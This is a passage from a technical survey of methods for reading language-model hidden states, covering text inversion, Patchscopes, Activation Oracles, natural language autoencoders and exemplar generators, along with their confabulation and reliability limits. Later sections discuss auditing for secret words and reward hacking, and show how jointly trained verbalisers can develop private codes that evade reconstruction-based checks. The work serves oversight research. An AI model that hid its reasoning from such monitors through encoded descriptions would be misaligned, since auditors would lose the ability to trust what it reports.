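| 128 | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| 256 | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.68 |

About half the words survive at 16 tokens, and as texts get longer, the wording is lost before the topic. To test how much the second model could guess without using the state, Zhao and colleagues trained an adapter on states paired with unrelated texts. ROUGE-L at 16 tokens fell from 0.47 to 0.08, so most of the recovered wording at that length comes from the state. They did not repeat this control for longer texts. Two unrelated passages of 256 tokens share many common words, so the ROUGE-1 of 0.30 at that length may reflect little real recovery.

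The scores for names and details also reflect lenient grading. In the version for medical texts, the rating instructions count an age within five years of the true one as a close match. In the reconstructions, a page listing people called Rob James, one of them a singer, came back as a page about people called Mark Jones, again with a singer. A list of 18 films submitted to the 37th Academy Awards became a list of 14 films submitted to the 80th. An auditor would learn what kind of text the model had read, but could not rely on any name or number in the reconstruction.

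Zhao and colleagues also adapted vec2text to last-token states. Repeated correction had worked well on sentence embeddings but did not help here. Token F1 on Wikipedia texts was 0.31 both before correction and after 50 rounds. They suggest that the difference between two last-token states poorly indicates which words are wrong. Too little training data may also have contributed, since Morris and colleagues had used 5 million passages.

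The best layer for reconstructing text from differs between models. It fell between about layers 10 and 15 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B but was layer 26 of 28 in Gemma-7B, where ROUGE-1 reached 0.64 at 16 tokens. A poor reconstruction from one layer is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost the text.

### What a state ignores

A single reconstruction can't show which of its details the state actually determines. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, address this by looking for many inputs at once. For an activation z, they define the set of inputs

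B = { x : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε }

where f(x) is the activation that the model computes for input x, D is a measure of distance, and ε is a threshold. Whatever all the inputs in this set have in common is information that the activation holds. Whatever varies freely among them is information that it ignores, or holds only faintly.

The set is usually too large to list, so Huang and colleagues train a decoder to generate inputs from an activation. They add noise and randomness to make its outputs more varied, then run each output through the original model to check whether the resulting activation falls within ε of the target.

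One of the models Huang and colleagues tested counts letters. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it should answer 8, because "v" occurs eight times before the bar. They examined an input in which the letter to count was "g" and the answer was 3. At the "g" after the bar, once the first layer had finished, every sampled input within the threshold also had "g" as the letter to count and contained three of them. At the colon, one layer later, the samples still had a count of three, but the letter to count varied. The model had carried the count forward and largely dropped the letter's identity, which was no longer necessary for producing the answer.

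A second model adds three-digit numbers. The activations behind the first digit of its answer held the hundreds digits and whether the tens digits produce a carry, but did not consistently hold the carry from the ones. That carry matters in a sum like 152 + 249, where the tens digits add up to 9 and the extra one changes the first digit of the answer. This gap accounted for all of the model's first-digit mistakes. Huang and colleagues confirmed the flow of information by replacing activations with those from altered inputs and observing how the answer changed. This result is more useful to an auditor than a reconstructed sum would be, because the auditor can use it to predict which inputs the model will get wrong.

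The method depends on the choice of ε, which Huang and colleagues adjusted until the samples showed a coherent pattern. Details that vary within the threshold are faint at that point in the model, but they may still matter if a later step amplifies them. Partway through the first layer of the counting model, some inputs with four "g"s were closer to the target than one input with three. The rest of the layer then moved the inputs with four outside the threshold.

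The check on each sample guarantees that it belongs to the set, but not that the samples represent the whole set. If the decoder never produces some kind of input, the activation will seem more specific than it is. To rule this out in one case study, Huang and colleagues listed the possible inputs, which wouldn't be feasible for ordinary prose. Their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, and their most detailed results come from narrow tasks with a fixed input format.

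### From distinct states to readable ones

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that if an attempt to read a hidden state fails, "it is not because the information is missing". This is true in the weak sense of their theorem, in which two states count as different even if they differ only in the twentieth decimal place.

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (Badger, 2026) proposes a stricter definition, in which a model is invertible only if the inverse can be found with a feasible amount of computation. Badger trained small language models on web texts of 512 tokens, froze them, and trained a decoder to reconstruct each text from its last state. The decoder got 5.0% of tokens right for a transformer trained to predict the next token, and 4.7% for one with random weights, presumably by guessing common tokens. The theorem covers random weights too, so both transformers gave different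 texts different states, but this barely helped the decoder.

A vector of that size can hold more of the text. When Badger trained the same kind of transformer to store its input for later reconstruction, a decoder recovered 33.5% of tokens from a state of the same size. Badger argues that next-token prediction usually needs only a few of the earlier tokens, so training does little to make the model keep the others in an accessible form. A better decoder might still recover more. Zhao and colleagues got higher scores, but with larger models and much shorter texts, and ROUGE, unlike Badger's measure, gives credit for a word in the wrong position.

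Numerical precision sets a firmer limit, because the theorem treats hidden states as exact real numbers but computers round them. A state in Llama-3.1-8B consists of 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. A token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits, so there are more possible texts of 3,900 tokens than possible states. The model accepts texts of up to 128,000 tokens, so some of them must share a last state, and one rounded state cannot identify every text the model can read. This doesn't prove that any two sensible documents share one, since nearly all possible texts are gibberish. Keeping the states for every token avoids the problem because the number of states grows with the text.

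von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, measured the effect of rounding in Llama and Qwen models. There were no collisions among the sampled texts at full precision or when hidden states were rounded to 8 bits, but a small number appeared at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues had found none in models with 4-bit weights, which is a different test. Rounding the weights changes the calculation, while rounding the states can directly merge two that were close together. von Strauss also points out that the proof doesn't cover training that clips large updates or computes them at low precision, and both are common. For most models in use, the better evidence for distinct states is therefore that searches for collisions have found so few.

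This work guarantees nothing about vectors that no text produced. A finite number of texts can produce only a finite number of states, so the theorem applies to almost none of the possible vectors. Given a steering vector as its target state, SipIt would most likely test the whole vocabulary without finding a match. Rep2Text would still return a sentence, because its second model generates text for any vector it receives.

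## How do reader models put an activation into words?

Rep2Text tries to recover the studied model's input text. An auditor often already has that text and wants to know how the model represents it at a particular point. A reader is a language model that takes another model's hidden state as input and generates text about it. Depending on the design, it generates a description, an answer to a question, or an exemplar, which is a new text meant to produce a similar state in the studied model.

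### Single tokens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, gets words out of a hidden state without a reader. It estimates which tokens the state makes the model more likely to produce, either next or later in the text. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, give its formula. For one layer, the method measures how a small change in the state at position t alters the last layer's state at that position and later ones, then averages over many texts:

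J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over texts and positions t′ ≥ t

It multiplies a state h by J, applies the model's final normalisation N, and uses the matrix W with which the model normally scores every token in its vocabulary:

scores = W N(J h)

According to *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), the top tokens show what the state makes the model more likely to say across contexts. The calculation works on any vector of the right length, and *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses it to interpret directions as well as states.

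The J-lens returns only single tokens. Gong and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The model has to infer "black hole" to answer "event horizon", but the J-lens could show only "black", ranked eighth. Their extension has the model complete such fragments into phrases, then scores each phrase against the activation. It ranked the right phrase in the top ten for 36.6% of 2,400 prompts.

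### Prompting a model without training it

A language model can already explain a word or summarise a passage. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, use this ability by putting a hidden state where a word would normally go:

1. They run the studied model on a source prompt and copy the hidden state h at one token and layer.
2. They run the same model, or another one, on a target prompt with a placeholder, such as "Tell me facts about X".
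3. At a chosen layer, they replace the placeholder's hidden state with f(h), where f converts between the two models' vectors. If both are the same model, f can leave h unchanged.
4. The remaining layers process the inserted state, and the model continues the text.

The target prompt determines what kind of information comes out. "The capital of X is" elicits one fact, while a prompt that lists several words, each written twice, makes the model likely to repeat whatever the state represents. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a prompt for describing entities to follow the last token of "Alexander the Great" through the layers. The model first described Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and only later Alexander.

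Ghandeharioun and colleagues also compared Patchscopes with probes, which are small classifiers trained on hidden states to detect one chosen property. Patchscopes needed no training data and did significantly better on six of twelve tests of factual and commonsense knowledge, and about as well on five of the others. But as the researchers acknowledge, a correct answer doesn't prove that the hidden state contained it. If a state represents France and the target prompt asks for its capital, the later layers can supply "Paris" themselves. The method guarantees only that nothing from the source prompt except that state reaches the answer.

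Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) developed a similar method, *SelfIE*, at about the same time. Their prompt asks a chat model to summarise a message, with five placeholders in place of the message. At the third layer of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, they replace all five with the state they want to interpret. They tested this on descriptions of simulated rooms, asking which of two conditions an object was in. The answers were right 60% to 80% of the time, depending on the layer the state came from, while guessing would presumably have been right about half the time. This was about as good as a probe trained on 100 examples.

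SelfIE also tries to separate what the state contributes from what the model adds as it writes. For each token wᵢ of the interpretation, it computes

relevancy = P(wᵢ | prompt, earlier tokens, state) − P(wᵢ | prompt, earlier tokens)

Suppose the output is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". If the state represents only the mountain, "Everest" should get a high score. The words about tourism should score near zero, since the model would probably have written them after "Mount Everest" anyway. A high score shows only that the state made the word more likely. The word may still come from a fact that the model recalled in response to the state.

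### Training a reader to answer questions

An untrained model has never had a middle-layer state in place of a word, so training should help. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned language models to answer questions about hidden states. The input gives the layer number, one placeholder for each state and a question, such as whether the sentiment is positive. After the oracle's second layer, they add each vector v to the hidden state h at its placeholder:

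h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

They add the vector to the placeholder's state because replacing that state made the states grow too large during training. The formula gives every vector the same length as the state it is added to, so one oracle can read vectors of very different lengths. But the oracle therefore can't distinguish a weak steering vector from a strong one pointing the same way.

The oracle's training data has about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the oracle answers questions about a chatbot's standing instructions, given states from the chatbot's conversations. In the second, it answers yes-or-no questions made from seven classification tasks, such as whether a statement is true. In the third, it gets the states of 1 to 20 neighbouring tokens and predicts the 1 to 20 tokens before or after them. This third kind needs no labels, so any text can supply examples. In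 all three, the oracle is trained to predict the correct answer token by token.

Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles for four models, which also handled seven classification tasks absent from the oracles' training data. Training took only 10 processor-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model. However, the oracles often guessed wrong, and they were not trained to express uncertainty.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, attribute part of this to the training questions about standing instructions. Many are about details that the states may not contain, which trains an oracle to guess or be vague. In their replacement data, another language model splits the studied model's written reasoning in two and asks a question about the second part that should be hard to answer from the first part's text but plausibly answerable from its hidden states.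 This change alone raised the score on their benchmark, where zero is chance, from 0.244 to 0.310. Using states from five neighbouring layers, training on the studied model's own writing and doubling the injection strength brought it to 0.435. The researchers call the capability gain marginal but find the answers more specific and easier to use.

They also show that small choices in testing can make an oracle look much worse than it is. When they asked the original oracle why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, it scored 1.26 out of 5 given only the last hidden state and 2.10 given the states of the last 50 tokens. On a yes-or-no test for sycophancy, it was right half the time because it nearly always answered "No". But it gave "Yes" a higher probability for a sycophantic case than for a non-sycophantic one about 83% of the time (an AUC of about 0.83).

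An oracle's abilities depend heavily on which training questions its developers chose. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) kept the training recipe fixed and changed the data. The AUC for detecting reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, rose from 0.81 to 0.95. But the AUC fell on the four other tests, and the average dropped from 0.85 to 0.82.

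### Describing a state well enough to rebuild it

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe a hidden state without anyone having to choose questions to ask about it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. The verbaliser turns a hidden state into a description, and the reconstructor turns the description back into a hidden state. If the reconstruction is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the state's information.

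The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the studied model. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector. The vector, scaled to a fixed length, replaces one token's input vector before the first layer. The verbaliser then writes a description in four or five short passages. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study. It reads the description, and a learned linear map converts its state at the last token into a prediction of the original vector.

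For a state h and a description z, the pair minimises

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's prediction. To make results comparable across models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average hidden state. Predicting h̄ every time gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what it would be if the reconstructor ignored the description and always predicted the average.

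Training from scratch was unstable. In some early runs, the verbaliser wrote garbled text even as the FVE rose, because the reconstructor could still decode it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the features a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to write these summaries from the hidden states at the cut-off points, and the reconstructor learns to reconstruct the hidden states from the summaries. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

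The main training then needs only hidden states. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each state, and reinforcement learning makes the descriptions with smaller reconstruction errors more likely. A penalty limits how far the verbaliser drifts from its earlier way of writing. The reconstructor learns at the same time to predict the original state from the new descriptions. The trained NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, but still wrote in the style of Claude's summaries.

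A higher FVE doesn't always make the descriptions more useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tracked NLAs for an 8-billion-parameter model during training. Scores on all their tests improved quickly over the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about the methods the model used on mathematics problems and about the period in which a book was written. One possible reason is that quoting the original text also helps the reconstructor, so quotes may crowd out information an auditor would value more.

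How well an NLA works also depends on which layer the activation comes from. For some models trained to keep a word secret, the NLA recovered the word more reliably from an early-layer state, even though it was trained on layer 24. Bazzani and Mossing therefore gave the verbaliser the states from 28 layers at once. This version did about as well as the original or better on their tests.

Running an NLA takes a lot of computation because it generates up to about 500 tokens for each hidden state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the states over a stretch of text and describing the average. This helped to detect fabricated information, which left signs throughout the passage, but made the secret words harder to find because they appeared mainly at the start of an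 answer.

### Writing text that reproduces the state

In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) train a reader, called a maximally-activating example metamodel (MAEM), to write exemplars. The MAEM starts as a copy of the studied model, Qwen3.6-27B, and receives a vector after its second layer through the same formula as an Activation Oracle.

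Training begins with 8 million pairs of vectors and texts. Half the vectors are hidden states from web pages, paired with the text that produced them. The other half are directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states down into a large dictionary of directions, each ideally representing one recognisable feature. De Schamphelaere and colleagues pair each direction with passages whose hidden states activate it strongly.

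Next comes reinforcement learning, which needs vectors but no texts. The MAEM writes eight texts for each vector v, and the studied model reads them. If h_t(x) is the studied model's hidden state at token t of text x, at layer 42, the score is

s(v, x) = max over t of cos(v, h_t(x))

Training makes higher-scoring texts more likely, counting only the last 16 tokens of each text and subtracting a small penalty for length. The studied model's weights stay fixed, and it never receives v while processing the text, so its states depend only on the text. An NLA's reconstructor, by contrast, changes during training and can adapt to the verbaliser's wording.

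For the final tests, De Schamphelaere and colleagues subtract the average hidden state from both vectors before computing the cosine. Hidden states share a large component, which would otherwise make unrelated ones look similar. The table gives this centred cosine for two sets of hidden states from texts outside the training data. Corpus search takes the best-matching passage from 10 million tokens of web text.

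| Method | 400 states from the ends of passages | 486 states from random positions |
|---|---|---|
| MAEM, one sample | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| MAEM, best of 64 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| NLA | 0.64–0.74 | 0.57–0.65 |
| Corpus search | 0.60 | 0.57 |

Given the same vectors, an untrained copy of the model scored only 0.19 on the random positions, even with the best of eight attempts. A single MAEM sample beat corpus search for 92% of those states. The exemplars were also fluent, and an independent language model assigned them slightly higher probability than the original passages.

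The comparison with NLAs is less informative because an NLA learns to describe a state, not to reproduce it. A description such as "this passage is about breast milk" can be correct without putting the model in the state it was in while reading the passage.

The MAEM's advantage over corpus search shrinks as the corpus grows. Each doubling of the corpus raised the search score by about 0.025. De Schamphelaere and colleagues don't extrapolate beyond 10 million tokens, but at that rate, search would match a single MAEM sample at just under 2 billion tokens, which is small for a collection of web text. The MAEM would still use much less compute. Generating 64 exemplars for a state took 3.35 processor-seconds, while searching just 10 million tokens took 6.3.

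The MAEM learned only from English web text and features found in it, but it beat a search of the relevant corpus in 12 of 21 other languages and technical domains. It did worse in seven, including Hindi, Thai and two languages for computer-checked proofs, and the results for the other two were unclear. For Greek, a language classifier recognised 36% of the best exemplars as Greek, compared with 84% of the passages found by search. Either the classifier is unreliable on short texts or a text in the wrong language can score well.

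The exemplars for a given vector also tend to resemble one another. For features from a sparse autoencoder, a set of eight contained the equivalent of 2.2 distinct texts, compared with 2.9 for corpus search. This makes the exemplars less useful for working out what a feature responds to. Descriptions written from MAEM exemplars matched 38% of the passages that activate a feature, while descriptions written from corpus passages matched 71%. For 6.5% of features, none of 64 exemplars activated the feature.

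All of these results come from one studied model and one MAEM, trained on a single layer. De Schamphelaere and colleagues didn't compare the two stages of training at equal compute, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy is due to reinforcement learning.

### What an auditor can check

| Design | Where the vector enters | What training uses | What training rewards | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
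| Patchscopes, SelfIE | replaces a placeholder's state at a chosen layer | no training | nothing | continuation of a prompt |
| Activation Oracle | added after the second layer | a million questions and text-prediction tasks | the expected answer | answer |
| NLA | replaces a token's input vector | summaries, then hidden states alone | accurate reconstruction | description |
| MAEM | added after the second layer | 8 million vector–text pairs, then vectors alone | a matching state in the studied model | exemplar |

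An auditor who doubts an exemplar can run a re-embedding check, which takes one forward pass (a single run of the text through the studied model). A high score means the text puts the model in a state close to the target, regardless of how the MAEM was trained or whether the auditor trusts it.

An exemplar can score highly without preserving the facts in the original text. One of De Schamphelaere and colleagues' targets came from an article reporting that milk from different mothers varied, and an exemplar about different mothers' gut bacteria scored 0.88. Another target came from a passage about the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, and an exemplar about the 2020 recession scored 0.81. Both exemplars kept the kind of statement and the point the sentence had reached, but changed the subject or event. The auditor still has to decide which of these shared elements the state represents. Several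 varied exemplars, like those from InversionView, would help, but the MAEM tends to produce exemplars that are similar to each other.

No comparable check exists for a description. If an NLA writes that the model suspects a user of lying, the auditor can look for lies in the conversation but has no record of what the model suspected. Reconstruction tests only the description as a whole, and it depends on a second model trained alongside the one that wrote the description. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that a good reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to regenerate the state. In an artificial setting where the truth was known, verbalisers and reconstructors trained together consistently developed private codes, in which the reconstruction relied on false statements.

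Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their own NLAs. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the information doesn't seem to depend on exact wording. These tests could still miss a code made of false statements, because translating a statement doesn't change what it claims.

They also tested a description by editing it. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description of its state mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two vectors to the model's state made the model rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This is good evidence that the description reflected the planned rhyme. But the method needs a separate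 experiment for each claim and works only for claims that predict a visible change in behaviour.

Descriptions can still reveal more than exemplars. De Schamphelaere and colleagues used 92 prompts that require the model to think of something the text doesn't name, such as the large mammal that rhymes with "chair". They counted how often the missing word appeared in any of eight outputs. It appeared for 81.5% of the prompts with NLAs, 50.0% with the MAEM and 20.7% with the J-lens, for which they used the top ten tokens from the same layer. NLA outputs were about four times as long as the MAEM's, which gave them more chances to include the word. But the NLA still led by 71% to 51% when a language model judged the outputs and they subtracted the judge's false positives on unrelated words. Auditors can therefore find more by using descriptions as well as exemplars, though they need something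 besides the descriptions to tell which claims to believe.

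## Does the text come from the vector or from the reader?

A reader's output can come from its own knowledge as well as from the vector. If it outputs "Paris" when given a hidden state from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, the studied model may have recalled the city and encoded it in the state, the reader may have inferred it from the tower's name, or the reader may have guessed, making little use of the state. An auditor usually wants privileged information, meaning knowledge held in a model's internal state that its input text alone does not give, and the output "Paris" doesn't show whether the auditor has found any.

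### Answering without the vector

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2026) checks whether common benchmarks can tell these cases apart. It tests Patchscopes, which reads one token's state, and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), a fine-tuned question-answering reader that reads the states of every token at one layer. Activation Oracles build on LIT's design. The benchmark has six kinds of question, such as naming the currency of a country mentioned in the text. An answer counts as correct if the right word appears in the reader's first 20 tokens.

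Li and colleagues then asked the model under study the same questions, showing it the input text but no hidden states. This gave them a baseline with the same general knowledge. With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT and the baseline both averaged 0.64, and Patchscopes averaged 0.38. With Ministral 8B, the baseline scored 0.68, LIT 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27. The Patchscopes scores were unstable, since running the Llama evaluation in a different order raised the average from 0.38 to 0.49.

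In a second experiment, they trained an inverter on 8.8 million web passages and used it to reconstruct the benchmark's input texts from the states at layer 15. BLEU was 95 out of 100 with the states of all tokens, but the best inverter reached only 13 with one token's state. An ordinary Llama model then answered the benchmark's questions from the reconstructed text alone. It averaged 0.64 on texts reconstructed from all states, the same as LIT, and about 0.3 on those reconstructed from one state, somewhat below Patchscopes. But Patchscopes got credit if any of 32 attempts contained the answer, and with a single attempt it averaged about 0.1.

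Both experiments are about the benchmark, which gives the same score to a reader that extracts the studied model's memory of a currency and to one that recognises the country and answers from its own memory. The results don't show that readers ignore the states. LIT never saw the input text, so for most questions it could only have learned from the states which country or athlete was meant.

### Invented people

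Li and colleagues tested whether a reader's text comes from what the studied model learned or from what the reader itself learned. They fine-tuned the studied model on biographies of invented people and interviews with them, but did not show this material to the reader. Their dataset, PersonaQA, gives each person a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music.

The dataset has three versions. In the original, the attributes fit what someone might guess from the person's name. In the shuffled version, the same attributes are assigned at random, and in the fantasy version they are also invented. The table gives accuracy with Llama, averaged over the six attributes.

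| Version | Input text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Both readers did reasonably well only when they could guess from the name. When they read states from the model trained on shuffled facts, their answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones it had learned. Most of the 0.12 for Patchscopes comes from sports and board games, which have so few possible answers that 32 attempts are likely to include the right one.

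The zeros in the last row are hard to interpret. To name an invented food, a reader would have to spell out a word it had never seen. The studied model also may not have recalled the fact within the first 15 of its 32 layers, the only ones tested. Li and colleagues confirmed that the model had learned the facts, but this dataset was too small to train a probe that would show whether the states contained them. The shuffled version is better evidence about readers because its answers are ordinary words, and LIT still got nearly all of them wrong.

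Another test gives the clearest sign that readers use their own knowledge. Li and colleagues made a larger fantasy dataset, with 200 people and at most ten possible values for each attribute, and this time trained the reader on the facts too. LIT's average accuracy was 0.24 when the studied model had learned the facts and 0.27 when it had not. Patchscopes scored 0.35 and 0.37 in the same conditions. A reader trained on a short list of possible answers will get some right by guessing, but if it reported only what the studied model had learned, its accuracy should have been much lower when that model had never learned the facts.

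These experiments cover only two reader designs and models of about 8 billion parameters, but they point to a problem for audits. A reader usually starts as a copy of the studied model, so it contains the same information on most subjects and can give a correct answer without extracting anything from the vector. The two models differ in what the studied model learned later, which is often what the auditor is looking for.

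### Knowledge that the input does not give

Other readers have passed tests of this kind. In one, researchers fine-tune a model to hint at a secret word without ever writing it, and an Activation Oracle must name the word from the model's hidden states. The word is in the model's weights, not its input. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, ran this test with 20 secret words, four oracles and 6,000 samples per oracle. Without the hidden states, an oracle would get the same input for every word, so it could be right at most 5% of the time. The oracles were right 22% to 43% of the time when they wrote their answers freely.

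Activation Oracles can convey privileged information. But the task is easier than PersonaQA, because the secrets are common words and the prompts lead the studied model to represent them.

The oracles were still wrong more often than right, so an auditor needs to know which answers to trust. Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways to get a confidence score. The AUC in the table is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, so a score with an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

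| Source of the confidence score | Accuracy of the answers | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each of the 20 candidate words | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probability of the words in the answer | 22–43% | 0.67–0.91 |
| Probability of the label "very high" when asked for confidence | 22–43% | 0.64–0.81 |
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 |

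In one case where the secret word was "blue", an oracle's stated confidence was 100% for both a correct and an incorrect answer. Confidence estimated from agreement among the samples was 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the incorrect one.

Scoring the candidates raises accuracy because most wrong answers in free text name none of the 20 words. The oracles instead wrote "secret" or "password", or nothing, even though they often had information about the word that their answers did not show. But an auditor searching for an unknown objective has no list of candidates. Torrielli and colleagues recommend using agreement among samples in that case, and found that five secret words with known answers were enough to calibrate it as a probability. Agreement only measures consistency, so a reader that always makes the same guess from a person's name would agree with itself perfectly even if the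 guess were wrong.

NLA descriptions have also been more useful than the input text for some classification tasks. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B predict a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written and the native language of an essay's author, after removing documents that gave the answer away. For almost all of 32 wordings of the question, Qwen was more accurate when given NLA descriptions of its own hidden states than when given the document.

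This comparison, which the older benchmarks failed, has limits. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the documents alone, so the evidence was in the text, but Qwen couldn't report it when asked. Some of the skill may also come from the reader, because the verbaliser, the half of an NLA that writes the descriptions, first learned from summaries by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

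### False claims in descriptions

NLA descriptions contain many confabulations, meaning specific claims that neither the vector nor its source text supports. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's states on ordinary text into claims and check each claim against the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names, quotations or other details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named the annals of the Joseon dynasty, which exist but weren't mentioned in the text. Most false claims were related to the text in this way.

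Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more likely to be correct if they recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also made the reconstruction of the state worse, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. They therefore advise reading descriptions for repeated themes. All this evidence comes from claims about the input text. Nobody could run the same checks on claims about what the model was thinking.

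*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how common the problem is in four NLAs that Anthropic has released for open models. In three separate roles, a language model judge answered questions from the description alone, compared the description's claims with the source text, and looked for faults in the writing. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the source. Yet from the same descriptions, the judge picked the text's true continuation out of ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time.

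One of their examples shows how both can be true. The source text says Jonn Hart is a stage name and the man's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly says that the passage gives someone's real name, but then offers three different names, all wrong.

The figures of 76% to 93% probably overstate the share of false claims, because a correct statement about what the model expected to read next would also count as unsupported if the source didn't imply it. But this explains the trend during training less well. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three models themselves, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate stayed flat for their own NLAs. Better reconstruction didn't make the descriptions more truthful in either study.

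Part of the reason may be that the training score gives no credit for some true information. An ordinary NLA's reconstructor must commit to a single vector. If all states have length 1 and μ(z) is the average of the states that fit a description z, the smallest expected squared error it can reach is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

Suppose the state is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down. But left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the error is 2 with or without the description.

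Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the state as well as the description:

x = a h + b ε, with a² + b² = 1

where h is the state, ε is random noise, and a and b set how much of each the copy contains. The reconstructor has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between "right" and "up", the word "horizontal" now settles the matter. The verbaliser earns more reward the more its description helps, added up over many noise levels.

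The table compares Flow-NLA with ordinary NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained on the same models. Accuracy measures how well the judge used the description to answer 12 kinds of question about the source text, such as its topic or tense.

| Studied model | Unsupported claims, ordinary NLA | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Accuracy, ordinary NLA | Accuracy, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
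| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA reduced confabulation without making the descriptions much less informative, but most claims remained unsupported. Its reward still depends on how well a description predicts the state, not on whether it is true, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that this reward can favour unsupported wording.

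For the last 50 training steps, Bazzani and Mossing directly rewarded descriptions for accuracy, which Claude Opus 4.8 scored against the text and several sampled continuations. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. When Bazzani and Mossing applied a similar penalty for false claims throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged.

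The judge ignored claims about the model's inner state because it couldn't check them, so this kind of training could make the checkable claims more reliable without improving the others. An auditor who assessed a description by its checkable claims might then put too much trust in its claims about the model's inner state.

### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction cannot test the claims that matter most. In their example, a description contains two claims, that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the apologetic words to find the right vector. If so, the claim about the model's decision could be false or missing, and the reconstruction score would barely change.

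Šekrst and Geld explain the deletion experiment in the same way. False claims related to the text helped reconstruction more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the reconstructor responds to closeness in subject. On this account, true claims help most because they are usually the closest.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* reports measurements that fit this argument. It replaced specific claims in NLA descriptions for Qwen2.5-7B with false alternatives, one at a time, and measured whether reconstruction got worse. Only about 2% of 1,517 claims made a detectable difference. This is a lower bound, because a control for the test's sensitivity recovered a topic known to be in the state only 28% of the time. Reconstruction also survived paraphrasing but collapsed when the content words were hidden, so it seems to depend mostly on the general subject.

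Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a more general version of the point. Let σ be a code that swaps every possible description for a different one, with no two sharing the same replacement. Suppose the verbaliser writes σ(z) instead of z, and the reconstructor R decodes the text before using it. Then

R(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = R(z)

and every reconstruction score stays the same, even if σ turns true statements into false ones. No score of this kind can guarantee that the words mean what a person would take them to mean.

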